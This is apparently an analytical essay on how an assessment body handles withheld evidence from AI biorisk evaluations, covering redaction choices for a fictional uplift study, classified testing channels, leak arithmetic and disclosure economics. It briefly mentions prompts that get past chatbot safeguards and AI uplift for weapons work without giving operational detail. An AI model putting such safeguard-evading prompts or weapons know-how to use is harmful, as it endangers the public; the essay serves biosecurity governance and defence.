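In biology, the closest equivalent to a software patch is a medical countermeasure, such as a vaccine or drug. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the paper could help someone defeat the smallpox vaccine. According to Lewis and colleagues, other experts thought the paper had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough and by prompting work on drugs. But a drug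 takes years to develop and manufacture, and it has to reach each patient. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine at all.

Delaying publication until a countermeasure exists can also hinder its development. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin had yet been developed. But withholding the sequence severely limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received strains of the organism, their results contradicted the earlier findings that the toxin was new and that existing antitoxins failed against it. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can also make it harder to assess a risk. Sharing the sequence early with a few trusted laboratories would probably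 have been better than waiting for an antitoxin.

Society can also defend itself by controlling materials. Esvelt (2018) argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that adequate screening of all DNA orders could remove the most serious foreseeable dangers from non-state attackers. A genetic sequence would then be less useful to someone who could not get the DNA made. If governments achieved such screening, the body could reconsider some of the details it had restricted, but not those that states could exploit with their own equipment.

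A detail's subject is only a rough guide to how long it will stay dangerous. It is better to ask whether a fix exists and will reach the people at risk. The answers can differ between details in the same biological uplift study. If the study includes a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, the company that hosts the chatbot can block the prompt, which then loses most of its value to attackers. But no company can block the prompt on copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the same point about specialised AI tools for biology, most of which are open source and lack safeguards.

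### Sorting the details of a fictional study

Imagine that a government institute offers an assessment body an unpublished study of 120 people with no laboratory training. Half of them used a chatbot and the internet, and half used the internet alone. The institute set both groups harmless laboratory tasks that stood in for work on a dangerous virus. In the chatbot group, 21 of 60 people succeeded (35%), compared with 9 of 60 in the other group (15%), so the uplift was 20 percentage points. The body might sort the details like this:

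| Detail | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | Publish | Every government needs it, and it contains no method |
| Number of participants, their background and the time allowed | Publish | Readers need these to judge the result, and attackers gain nothing |
| Task category | Generalise to "laboratory work relevant to viruses" | The exact technique would show where a chatbot is useful |
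| Number of graders, their qualifications and how often they agreed | Publish | This shows whether the scores are reliable |
| Grading rubric | Restrict | It lists what a correct procedure must contain |
| Sample question | Generalise by printing a harmless question of the same form and difficulty | Readers need to see the kind of question, not its subject |
| Elicitation effort: tools, attempts and hours | Publish | Readers need to know how hard the testers tried |
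| Prompts that got past the chatbot's safeguards | Delay until the company has blocked them | A fix is possible |
| Scores on each task | Generalise by printing one combined score | The differences would show where the chatbot helps most |
| Steps where people without the chatbot failed | Restrict | These may be the hardest pieces of the puzzle |
| Complete transcripts | Restrict | They may contain working instructions |

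The failure points show how the five questions work together. Novices are the most likely to benefit from a list of the steps where beginners fail, since an experienced virologist already knows which steps are difficult. Novices could find general descriptions of the work elsewhere, but would be much less likely to find such a list. Lewis and colleagues note that the scientific literature seldom conveys such practical knowledge. The list could save months of trial and error, and would stay useful for as long as people used the technique. Some defenders need the list too, including the company that makes the chatbot, which could train the chatbot to refuse help at those steps. But these defenders are few and the body can reach them privately, so it should restrict the list.

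Publishing the headline result creates an attention hazard, because people who would like to make a weapon would learn that a chatbot might help. Lewis and colleagues cite accounts that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme. Vaguer wording won't solve the problem, because the warning itself attracts attention. The body could avoid the hazard only by saying nothing, and governments would then lose the finding they most need. The additional attention is probably small, though, because several companies have said publicly that they cannot rule out such help from their models.

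Researchers on a real study have made the same choice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models can enable people with limited training to perform at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer. In their impact statement, the researchers acknowledge that this finding is an attention hazard. They publish aggregated results without operational detail, arguing that biosecurity specialists need a warning while there is time to prepare safeguards. The reasoning is sound, but the statement treats operational detail as a single category. With a list of decisions like the one above, critics could accept the omission of the rubric, for instance, and still ask for the graders' rate of agreement.

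The number of participants also affects how much weight readers should give the headline result. With 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about 5 to 35 percentage points. A government might respond differently to an uplift of 5 points than to one of 35. If the body withheld the number of participants because the study was "sensitive", readers could not tell how reliable the result was.

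Elicitation needs two rows because the number of attempts shows how hard the testers tried, while the wording of a successful prompt lets others repeat what they did. If the study had used a downloadable model, the body would have to restrict the wording instead of delaying its publication, since nobody could block the prompt on every copy. If the company objects to publishing even the number of attempts, its reason is commercial, and the body should record that reason instead of citing misuse.

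*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers giving outside evaluators full transcripts of companies' internal tests, which would help them find mistakes and misleading results but could also reveal hazardous information. It suggests safeguards such as removing sensitive passages that are not central to the results and limiting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security. An assessment body could ask for access on the same terms and publish nothing from the transcripts.

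Once it has sorted every detail, the body should check what the details it plans to publish reveal in combination. Suppose the report gave the order of the tasks and the average time that each group spent on each one. Neither looks dangerous alone, but a reader could use them to work out where the chatbot saved the most effort, which is roughly what the body had decided to restrict. The body can test the draft by asking a biologist who had no part in the study to reconstruct what is missing. If she can do it in an afternoon, the body should make the published details more general.

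### The dispute over excess secrecy

Advocates of caution stress that nobody can take back information once it is published. Writing after a laboratory had assembled the horsepox virus from commercially supplied DNA, the biologist Esvelt said he thinks most people would not have seen the connection with dangerous viruses until news articles spelled it out, although specialists already knew that such assembly was feasible. He also warns against citing hazardous sources that are already public. Each citation may seem nearly harmless, but together they make scattered technical details easy for anyone to find. He left the citations out of his own paragraph on the subject. *Protecting Sensitive Information* also argues for self-restraint, because gathering information from open sources is an established intelligence practice.

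Esvelt's advice is hard for an assessment body to follow fully, because its job is to gather scattered literature and show its sources. It can follow the advice in part by citing a policy review instead of a laboratory protocol when both support a finding. When only the protocol supports it, the body has to either leave the claim unsourced or add the protocol to a list of sources that attackers could use. For the most dangerous protocols, leaving the claim unsourced seems less harmful.

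Sceptics reply that people often assert the harm from publication without showing it, and that secrecy then protects the assertion from criticism. Critics made an early version of this argument after OpenAI decided in 2019 to withhold the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating program. Two master's students reproduced the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that, even if some states could build such a model themselves, many other potential wrongdoers have less access to AI expertise and computing power. But the students had at least tested one of the assumptions behind the decision.

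The argument became sharper in 2023 and 2024, when it turned to language models and bioterrorism. *Propaganda or Science* checked every citation on biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open-source models. It judged the best evidence to be statements by Anthropic, which rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest of the evidence led back to a single experiment with no control group, so nobody could tell whether the participants would have done as well with a search engine. A study of open models lacked such a comparison, and its authors conceded in an online discussion that it therefore did not show that current models significantly increased the risk. They said their main concern was future models. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) observed that many headlines nevertheless gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological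 weapons within reach of anyone who wanted them.

Better evidence has since answered part of this criticism. The 2026 novice study and Anthropic's own trial both found that models gave substantial help, so critics can no longer reasonably say that the concern rests on one poor experiment. But the critic also objected that outsiders cannot inspect the data, and that objection still applies to much of the evidence that companies hold, even if the companies' conclusions are correct.

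Estimates of the harm are still very rough. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts the results of capability tests into forecasts of deaths. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave similar median figures, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models that significantly help amateurs would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly from a small increase in the chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19. The estimate depends heavily on how many fairly competent bioterrorists there are, which nobody knows. If it is even roughly right, great caution about releasing such models makes sense. People who use such figures to justify redacting a sentence from an assessment still have to show how much of the harm that sentence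 would cause, because it would answer at most one of an attacker's questions, while a released model can keep answering them for years.

Secrecy also harms defenders. Schneier on Security's *The Non-Security of Secrecy* concedes that secrecy may keep information from less able terrorists, but argues that it does not improve security, because citizens cannot judge whether the government's countermeasures work. Swire argues that companies with market power tend to hide more than is good for society, and that government agencies, which face no market test, also have strong incentives to do so. These companies and agencies hold most of the evidence that an assessment body wants.

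Records of ordinary AI testing suggest that much of the information missing from published results has nothing to do with danger. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Where a developer and an outside party had reported the same kind of result, the outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The study shows that developers often omit basic information when they have no safety reason to do so. It does not measure excess secrecy about dangerous tests, because most of these benchmarks have no connection with weapons.

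The argument for caution is strong for rubrics, protocols and failure points, because a wrong decision to publish could not be reversed and few readers need these details. It is weak for sample sizes, graders' qualifications and testing effort, where nobody has described a plausible way for an attacker to benefit. The remaining disagreement is mostly about generalised findings, such as which broad stage of the work a model helps with. Such findings would help a government decide what to protect, but might also help an attacker decide what to try. The body should probably require whoever wants to withhold them to justify doing so. Otherwise, the uncertainty that Lewis and colleagues treat as a reason for caution would justify almost any redaction.

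Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a procedure for deciding what to withhold. He worries that exceptions for information hazards could become a cover for "selective opacity". A committee with at least one independent reviewer would have to answer five questions in writing: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, what level of disclosure the committee has chosen, and when it will reconsider. If any answer is missing, that is a reason to refuse the restriction.

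Navaie's committee would not have to say how many defenders need the material. An assessment body should add that question to the form, because the researchers who withheld the botulinum sequence could have completed all five parts convincingly and still slowed the search for an antitoxin. Navaie would also let outsiders challenge a restriction for being too broad or for staying in place past its review date. A second committee, with at least half its members new to the case, would then decide. Outsiders could challenge the withholding of a sample size without seeing anything secret. They would have much more trouble challenging the withholding of a rubric, because only someone who has read it can tell whether it is as dangerous as the committee believes.

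## Getting access to withheld evidence and keeping it safe

An assessment body can judge a withheld grading rubric only if the holder lets the body's members, or someone they trust, read it. Few holders have any duty to allow this, so the body has to know exactly what to ask for and convince the holder that the material will stay secret.

### What an assessor needs to see

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts the unpublished information about a model into four types. Each type has three levels of disclosure, depending on how a company weighs accurate testing against the risk of a leak. The lowest and highest levels look roughly like this:

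| Type of information | Minimal disclosure | Comprehensive disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics the developer excluded, and topics with both harmless and harmful uses that it kept | What the datasets contain, how the developer filtered them, and supervised searches of the data |
| Deployment settings | The system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the tools it can use | The design of the software around the model |
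| Internal test results | Brief statements about the tests, such as whether any results conflict | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of safeguards and of the types of incident the developer tracks | Direct access to the filters, and the prompts that the developer uses to train refusals |

Each type can change what a test result means. If a model fails to answer dangerous questions, its system prompt may show that it was instructed to refuse, in which case the failure is little evidence of what it knows. If its training data included a lot of advanced virology, a low score on a virology test is a reason to doubt the test.

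Evaluators may learn very little from a minimal disclosure. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This had some value, but OpenAI was both the company being tested and the only party that could compare the two sets of results.

Outside evaluators also need access to the model itself. With black-box access, they can only send it prompts and read its responses. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's internal numbers and train it further on their own data, and white-box access opens up all its internal workings to them. They need time as well. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

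An assessment body runs no tests itself, so it can ask for evaluators' reports instead of the model. This request is easier to grant because reading a report doesn't let anyone steal the model. But the body needs to know what access the evaluators had, since training the model further or examining its internals might reveal abilities that a few days of black-box testing missed.

The developer holds nearly all of this information. A government institute holds its own results and whatever the developer gave it, often under an agreement not to pass it on. Weapons agencies know which answers would help someone build a weapon, so they can tell whether a developer's test measures the right thing, but secrecy laws restrict what they can say.

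### What developers promise to share

Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy on how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria, including what each company commits to tell governments, other companies and the public.

| Company | Sharing information with governments and other companies | Telling the public about risks |
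|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 75% |
| G42 | 90% | 50% |
| Amazon | 75% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 75% |

Anthropic committed to notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level provides. It also committed to share worrying findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities with organisations such as safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, promised "more detailed information" to the government of the United Arab Emirates. Google DeepMind listed what it would share but described the recipients only as "appropriate government authorities". Seven of the 12 companies scored 25% or less on this criterion, though Anthropic's scores seem to refer to a policy it has since replaced.

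The scores measure written commitments, which can differ a lot from practice. OpenAI scored 10% for sharing with governments, yet it gives the British and American institutes access to models before release. Companies can also weaken their commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside testers probe its safeguards. By August, it said in its framework only that it "may" give vetted testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

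All 12 companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. An assessment body that relies on outside evaluations therefore can't rule out that it sees only the ones companies were willing to release, although the scores don't show that any company has suppressed a report. These policies also give the body no right of its own to receive information, because the recipients that Stelling and colleagues describe are governments, safety institutes and industry groups.

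### The classified and confidential channels

The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers' agreement to test models before release, and events in September 2026 showed that another government can interfere with this access. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked both companies not to give the institute their newest models until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6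 Astra before release.

The administration has apparently changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of a Telegraph story that American developers may again give the institute early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had commented, so the Telegraph is the only source for now. Even so, the best-funded institute of its kind, in a country closely allied to the United States, had failed to get access to at least one important model.

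The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from across the government can take part.

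According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their older agreements, so all five major American developers now participate, but the center has no permanent basis in law. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. An international panel would therefore have trouble finding out even what the tests are supposed to cover.

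The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has used its classified knowledge to help Anthropic detect concerning conversations about those weapons without disclosing all of that knowledge. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, and that Anthropic believed no one had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before. Anthropic says that after a year of testing, the agency wrote a list of signs that a conversation concerns weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or harmless.

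The two sides still could not show each other their real material, because the agency's was secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Instead, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the agency supplied, and the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

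These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, whereas conversations about nuclear weapons are rare in real use. The test was therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect, and the classifier later flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. The method is still promising for an assessment body, because it shows that an agency can sometimes write down what outsiders need at a lower level of secrecy. However, the agency did this for an American company after they had worked together for a year, and such relationships can deteriorate. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and that Trump and his defence secretary outlined a six-month phase-out of government use of its tools. It is unclear whether this affects the nuclear work.

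### Why an international panel cannot simply join

Governments mostly give security clearances to their own citizens and are not obliged to accept clearances issued by other governments. The UN panel's members come from 37 countries, some of which are rivals, and no government vouches for them because they serve in a personal capacity.

Clearances alone would not be enough, because under a rule called *originator control*, the state or agency that produces a secret decides who else may see it. If an American agency gives a finding to the UK institute, the institute can't pass it to the panel without American permission, even if every panel member holds a British clearance. A summary of the finding would normally need the same permission.

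Some restrictions apply to unclassified material. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an American export-control directive in 2026 that barred "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing two of the company's models. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone to make sure it complied. A government that will bar a company's foreign employees from accessing its models is unlikely to give a UN panel access to the government's own test records.

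Members' honesty is less reassuring when their states are rivals. Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so American officials would worry about what a Chinese member might have to reveal, however trustworthy she was. Chinese officials would have similar worries about an American member. A state can also learn from a rival's test report even if the report never leaks to the public, because it shows which dangers the rival is looking for and how well the rival can detect them.

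### What national institutes might pass on

If the panel cannot join these channels, it might still receive some of what comes out of them. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered what the two institutes should give their partners in the international network of institutes. She first asks whether sharing would help, for example by building trust or agreement on the risks. She then asks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. The answers put it into one of three categories:

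| Category | Default | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Share with the network | Standards for how to run evaluations |
| "Gray Area" | Decide case by case | Detailed evaluation methods, including ways of eliciting dangerous capabilities |
| "High Trust" | Do not share with the network, but perhaps with a specific ally | Results of pre-release tests, before the model's release |

Thurnherr mainly worries that developers might stop cooperating if an institute shares their information too widely, since both institutes depend on voluntary access. She also notes that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Both concerns are reasonable, but the resulting framework gives an assessment body the least access to the results and methods it needs most. A finding about biological uplift depends on these, with standards serving as useful background.

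Waiting can make evidence less sensitive. Thurnherr moves pre-release test results from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" once the developer has released the model, because a leak would then do less commercial damage. A panel that publishes once a year can usually wait for the release. It can't do this for a model that the developer uses internally and never releases, and some of the most dangerous models could fall into this group.

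Thurnherr's paper is a proposal, not a record of what the institutes do. At their first meeting, the network's members agreed to share research findings, technical tools and results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate". Their first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, so no institute had to reveal anything confidential about it. Later exercises compared how institutes test models in different languages and how they test AI agents. In December 2025 the network adopted a new name that refers to measurement, evaluation and science, which fits this focus on methods. Less is public about what members share privately in 2026. But if the American government was reluctant to let Britain test new models first, the rest of the network probably does not have free access to results on those models.

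### How treaty bodies keep secrets

Some international bodies already hold secrets that belong to rival states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an annex on confidentiality. A state can designate information it provides about itself as confidential. The director-general can also treat information as confidential if its release could damage the state it refers to or the working of the convention. Staff see only what they need for their jobs and sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The director-general can discipline staff who break the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission handles disputes between states and the organisation over breaches.

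The annex requires the OPCW to routinely give member states the data they need to be sure that others are complying. The OPCW can also release information if the state concerned consents. It sometimes publishes a summary and gives states the full document, as it did after the Salisbury poisoning of 2018.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard safeguards agreement bars it from giving other states what it learns through inspections, though it may report specific information to its Board of Governors. A state can also reject a proposed inspector. It can keep documents about a particularly sensitive plant design on its own premises, provided that inspectors can examine them there and come back to them later. An AI developer could offer access to its test transcripts on the same terms.

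These rules mainly protect what a state reveals about itself. The IAEA had a harder problem when other states gave it intelligence about Iran. In 2005 it received documents suggesting that Iran had worked on explosives and a missile warhead suitable for a nuclear weapon, and several governments later supplied more. Iran called the documents forgeries. In May 2008 the agency told its board that it had received much of the information only in electronic form and had no permission to give Iran copies. Iran objected that it could not properly answer documents it could not examine. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director-general, urged the governments that had supplied the documents to let him share them.

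In 2011 the agency judged the information credible overall, partly because more than ten member states had contributed and partly because it matched the agency's own findings. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Iran continued to deny this. The agency had good reasons for its conclusion, but the restrictions on the documents gave Iran an argument it could use for years and made it harder for the agency to question Iran about details. An AI panel would be in the same position if a government gave it intelligence that a foreign company's model had helped terrorists. Before accepting the file, the panel should ask whether it may show the file to the company.

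The EU's AI Act requires everyone involved in applying it to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the European Commission's AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. If the experts want documents from a company, they must make a reasoned request to the Commission, which can then require the company to answer.

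The UN panel could copy the European rules on minimal requests and deletion, but it has no power like the Commission's. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement, but the UN panel isn't a regulator, so it would probably need a separate agreement. The OPCW and the IAEA have permanent staff they can discipline, while the UN panel consists of scientists with other employers and has published no comparable rules.

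### How the risk of a leak grows

Suppose that each of *n* people who hold a secret has a probability *p* of leaking it, independently of the others. Each person keeps it with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1%, the chance of a leak is 5% with 5 people, 33% with 40 and 63% with 100. The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured *p* for an AI panel. The result also depends on the period covered. If each of 40 people has a 1% chance of leaking every year, the chance of a leak within five years is 87%.

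Members' chances of leaking are often not independent. If all the members read the material on one server, a single break-in exposes it, and the number of readers hardly affects that risk. Shared influences, such as training or the threat of prosecution, tend to make people leak together or not at all. In the extreme case where either everyone leaks or no one does, the chance of a leak from a group of 40 is 1%, rather than the 33% that independence implies. A larger group may also raise *p*, each member's chance of leaking, because a leaker is harder to identify among 100 people than among 5.

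Some members can also be more likely to leak than others, and then one person may matter more than the size of the group. If 39 members each have a 1% chance of leaking and the fortieth has a 50% chance because her government may force her to hand over the material, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 66%. Without her it is 32%. This helps explain why governments argue more about who gets access than about how many people do.

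People also leak because they think it is right. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models several well-meaning people who can each take an action alone, and who each estimate its value with some error. The action happens if even one person thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. Suppose that publishing a withheld finding would be a mistake, and that each of 40 panel members has an independent 2% chance of sincerely believing it should be published. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is then 55%, even though almost all of them judged correctly.

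Their remedy is for each person to give weight to what the others think, for instance by acting only if a majority would. A panel could require a member who wants to publish withheld evidence to make the case to the other members first. This would prevent some honest mistakes, but it would also let a majority suppress an embarrassing finding, so the member should be able to appeal to someone outside the panel.

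Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also describe the reverse problem, in which any one person can block an action, so good actions happen too rarely. Originator control creates this problem because each state that supplied secrets for a finding can block its publication. Adding sources therefore makes a finding harder to publish, even though it strengthens the finding. If a finding draws on secrets from five states, and each has a 10% chance of refusing publication without good reason, the chance that at least one blocks it is 41%.

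### Four ways to arrange access

| Arrangement | Members who see the original evidence | Chance that a member leaks it, at 1% each | States without an institute or a cleared member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | None | Zero | Know only what is public |
| Cleared subgroup | Perhaps 5 | 5% | Take the subgroup's word |
| Summaries from national institutes | None | Zero | Take the institutes' word |
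| Supervised reading room | Up to 40 | Up to 33%, or less if nobody can take copies | May have a member from their region who has seen it |

If none of the panel's members can see the withheld evidence, they are on an equal footing, but their governments are not. American and British officials would still know what their institutes found, while most other governments would have only the public record and whatever their allies chose to tell them. The United Nations panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Those countries could not fill the gap with their own tests.

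A cleared subgroup could examine the evidence more deeply than any other arrangement allows, because its members could go back to the holder with questions over several months. But the holder would decide who was acceptable, and for American evidence it would probably accept only Americans and citizens of close allies. A minister in Senegal would then have to trust a few scientists from rich countries, whom the American government had in effect chosen.

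Summaries from national institutes are cheaper and safer, and they may be the only option for classified evidence. The institute knows the material, and its government can approve the wording. But as with any attested summary, the panel can't see what the institute left out. A second institute's summary of the same evidence would not help much if both institutes belonged to the same alliance, and few poorer states have an institute that could write one.

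In a supervised reading room, members read the originals and leave without copies. *Expanding External Access* lists safeguards that other industries use, such as screening visitors, escorting them, giving them accounts that expire, recording which files they open and banning wireless connections on their devices. A member can still remember what she read, so the most dangerous protocols should stay out of the room unless a finding depends on them. Letting a foreigner read a classified or export-controlled document also still legally counts as disclosure, even if she takes nothing away. Reading rooms are therefore best suited to commercial secrets and to hazardous test material that the company's government allows it to show.

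Software might eventually replace some of these visits. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American center began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential. A panel member could then, for example, check a score against the original records without reading them. These tools are still cumbersome, and some need every party to be online at the same time. A few developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and those evaluators could answer some of the panel's questions.

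Of the four arrangements, only the reading room lets a member from a poorer state check the evidence herself. She may still be unable to do so if she can't get a visa, pay for the journey or understand a specialised biology test without help. The panel should cover her travel costs and let her bring a specialist it has vetted. It would also be wise to send about six members instead of all 40. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking the evidence, this would cut the chance of a leak from 33% to 6%. Some of the six places would be best reserved for members from countries without an institute. For classified evidence, poorer states would still have to rely on the institutes' summaries, and the panel should tell them which findings are based on those summaries.

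## Drawing conclusions from evidence readers cannot check

Panel members who have read withheld evidence must write for people who haven't. Those readers see a conclusion, and sometimes a test result, and must decide how much to trust it. Their decision should depend on how good the test was and why the rest of the material is missing, but they often don't know either.

### What a test result is worth without its method

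Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer then announces that its test found no such ability. The reader knows the test's false-positive rate (it wrongly flags 10% of harmless models), but not what share of dangerous models it catches.

If 200 of 1,000 models have the dangerous ability, the test clears 720 of the 800 that do not. If it catches 90% of the dangerous models, it also clears 20 of them by mistake, so about 3% of the models it clears are dangerous. If it catches only 30%, perhaps because the testers tried a few prompts and gave up, it clears 140 dangerous models, and about 16% of the models it clears are dangerous.

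| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models cleared | Harmless models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 720 | 3% |
| 30% | 140 | 720 | 16% |
| Unknown, with 90% and 30% equally likely | 80 on average | 720 | 10% |

The developer's announcement is the same in all three rows. If the developer withholds the method, a reader who considers both test designs equally likely ends with an estimate of 10%. That is half her original estimate, but more than three times what it would be if she knew the test was strong.

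Alarming results lose value in the same way. When the test flags a model, the chance that the model has the ability is 69% with the strong design and 43% with the weak one. A reader who doesn't know which design was used can only put the chance at 60%.

Running more tests may not help. Negative results from three weak tests with unrelated flaws would lower the 20% to about 10%. If all three tests share a flaw, such as a clumsy way of prompting the model, the second and third may add nothing, leaving the figure near 16%. A reader who learns only that a company ran three tests doesn't know whether they share a flaw.

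Testers would endanger nobody by publishing how hard they tried to elicit the model's capabilities, and readers would then have much of what they need to judge the test. A developer with a strong test also has a reason to publish its method. If a government demands extra safeguards whenever the risk is above 5%, publishing the method could help show that the risk is lower and spare the developer the expense. So when a developer doesn't publish its method, readers may suspect that the test was weak.

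### What silence means

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained in separate 1981 papers why an audience would suspect that silence hides unfavourable information. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) summarises the argument. The firm with the most favourable information discloses it, so the audience concludes that any silent firm has something less favourable. The firm with the second-best information then prefers to disclose too, and the same reasoning applies to each remaining firm in turn. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

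Suppose four AI companies have measured uplifts of 0, 10, 20 and 30 percentage points. If none of them publishes, readers assume the average of 15 for each. The companies with 0 and 10 look better if they publish, so they do. Readers now expect 25 from the remaining two, so the company with 20 publishes as well. Readers then know that the last company measured 30, even though it hasn't published. On this theory, readers are right to assume the worst of anyone who withholds a result.

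The argument works only if readers know that every company has a result, that publishing has no downside, and that nobody can fake a result. Tests for dangerous capabilities can fail all three conditions.

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) proposes two theories of why managers might withhold information even when disclosing it would not change the firm's future earnings. In the better-known one, investors are unsure whether the manager has any information, so they cannot tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news. Similarly, outsiders cannot tell a developer that withholds a test result it dislikes from one that never ran the test.

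Hazard is another innocent reason for a developer to withhold evidence, although publication would mostly harm the public rather than the firm. Hazard also makes false claims harder to rule out. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, notes that his theory of selective disclosure depends on managers being able to make verifiable announcements. A developer can announce that its test found nothing, but the transcripts that would prove it may be too hazardous to release.

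A second example shows how much the innocent reasons matter. Suppose that 20 of every 100 test results are bad, meaning that the model turned out to be dangerous, and that developers withhold all 20. If they publish all 80 good results, a withheld result is certain to be bad. If they withhold 60% of the good results as hazardous, that adds 48 to the 20, and a withheld result has only a 29% chance of being bad. In general, if *p* is the share of results that are bad, *b* the share of bad results that developers withhold and *g* the share of good results that they withhold, the chance that a withheld result is bad is

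*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*).

| Share of good results withheld | Chance that a withheld result is bad |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 100% | 20% |

The 29% figure assumes that the hazard of publishing a result does not depend on what the result is. For transcripts this is probably false. If a model gives wrong instructions for a dangerous procedure, an attacker gains little from reading them, whereas correct instructions are both a bad result and hazardous to publish. Good results should therefore need withholding much less often. If hazard justifies withholding only 10% of them, the chance that a withheld result is bad rises to 71%, and readers should worry much more when a result is not published.

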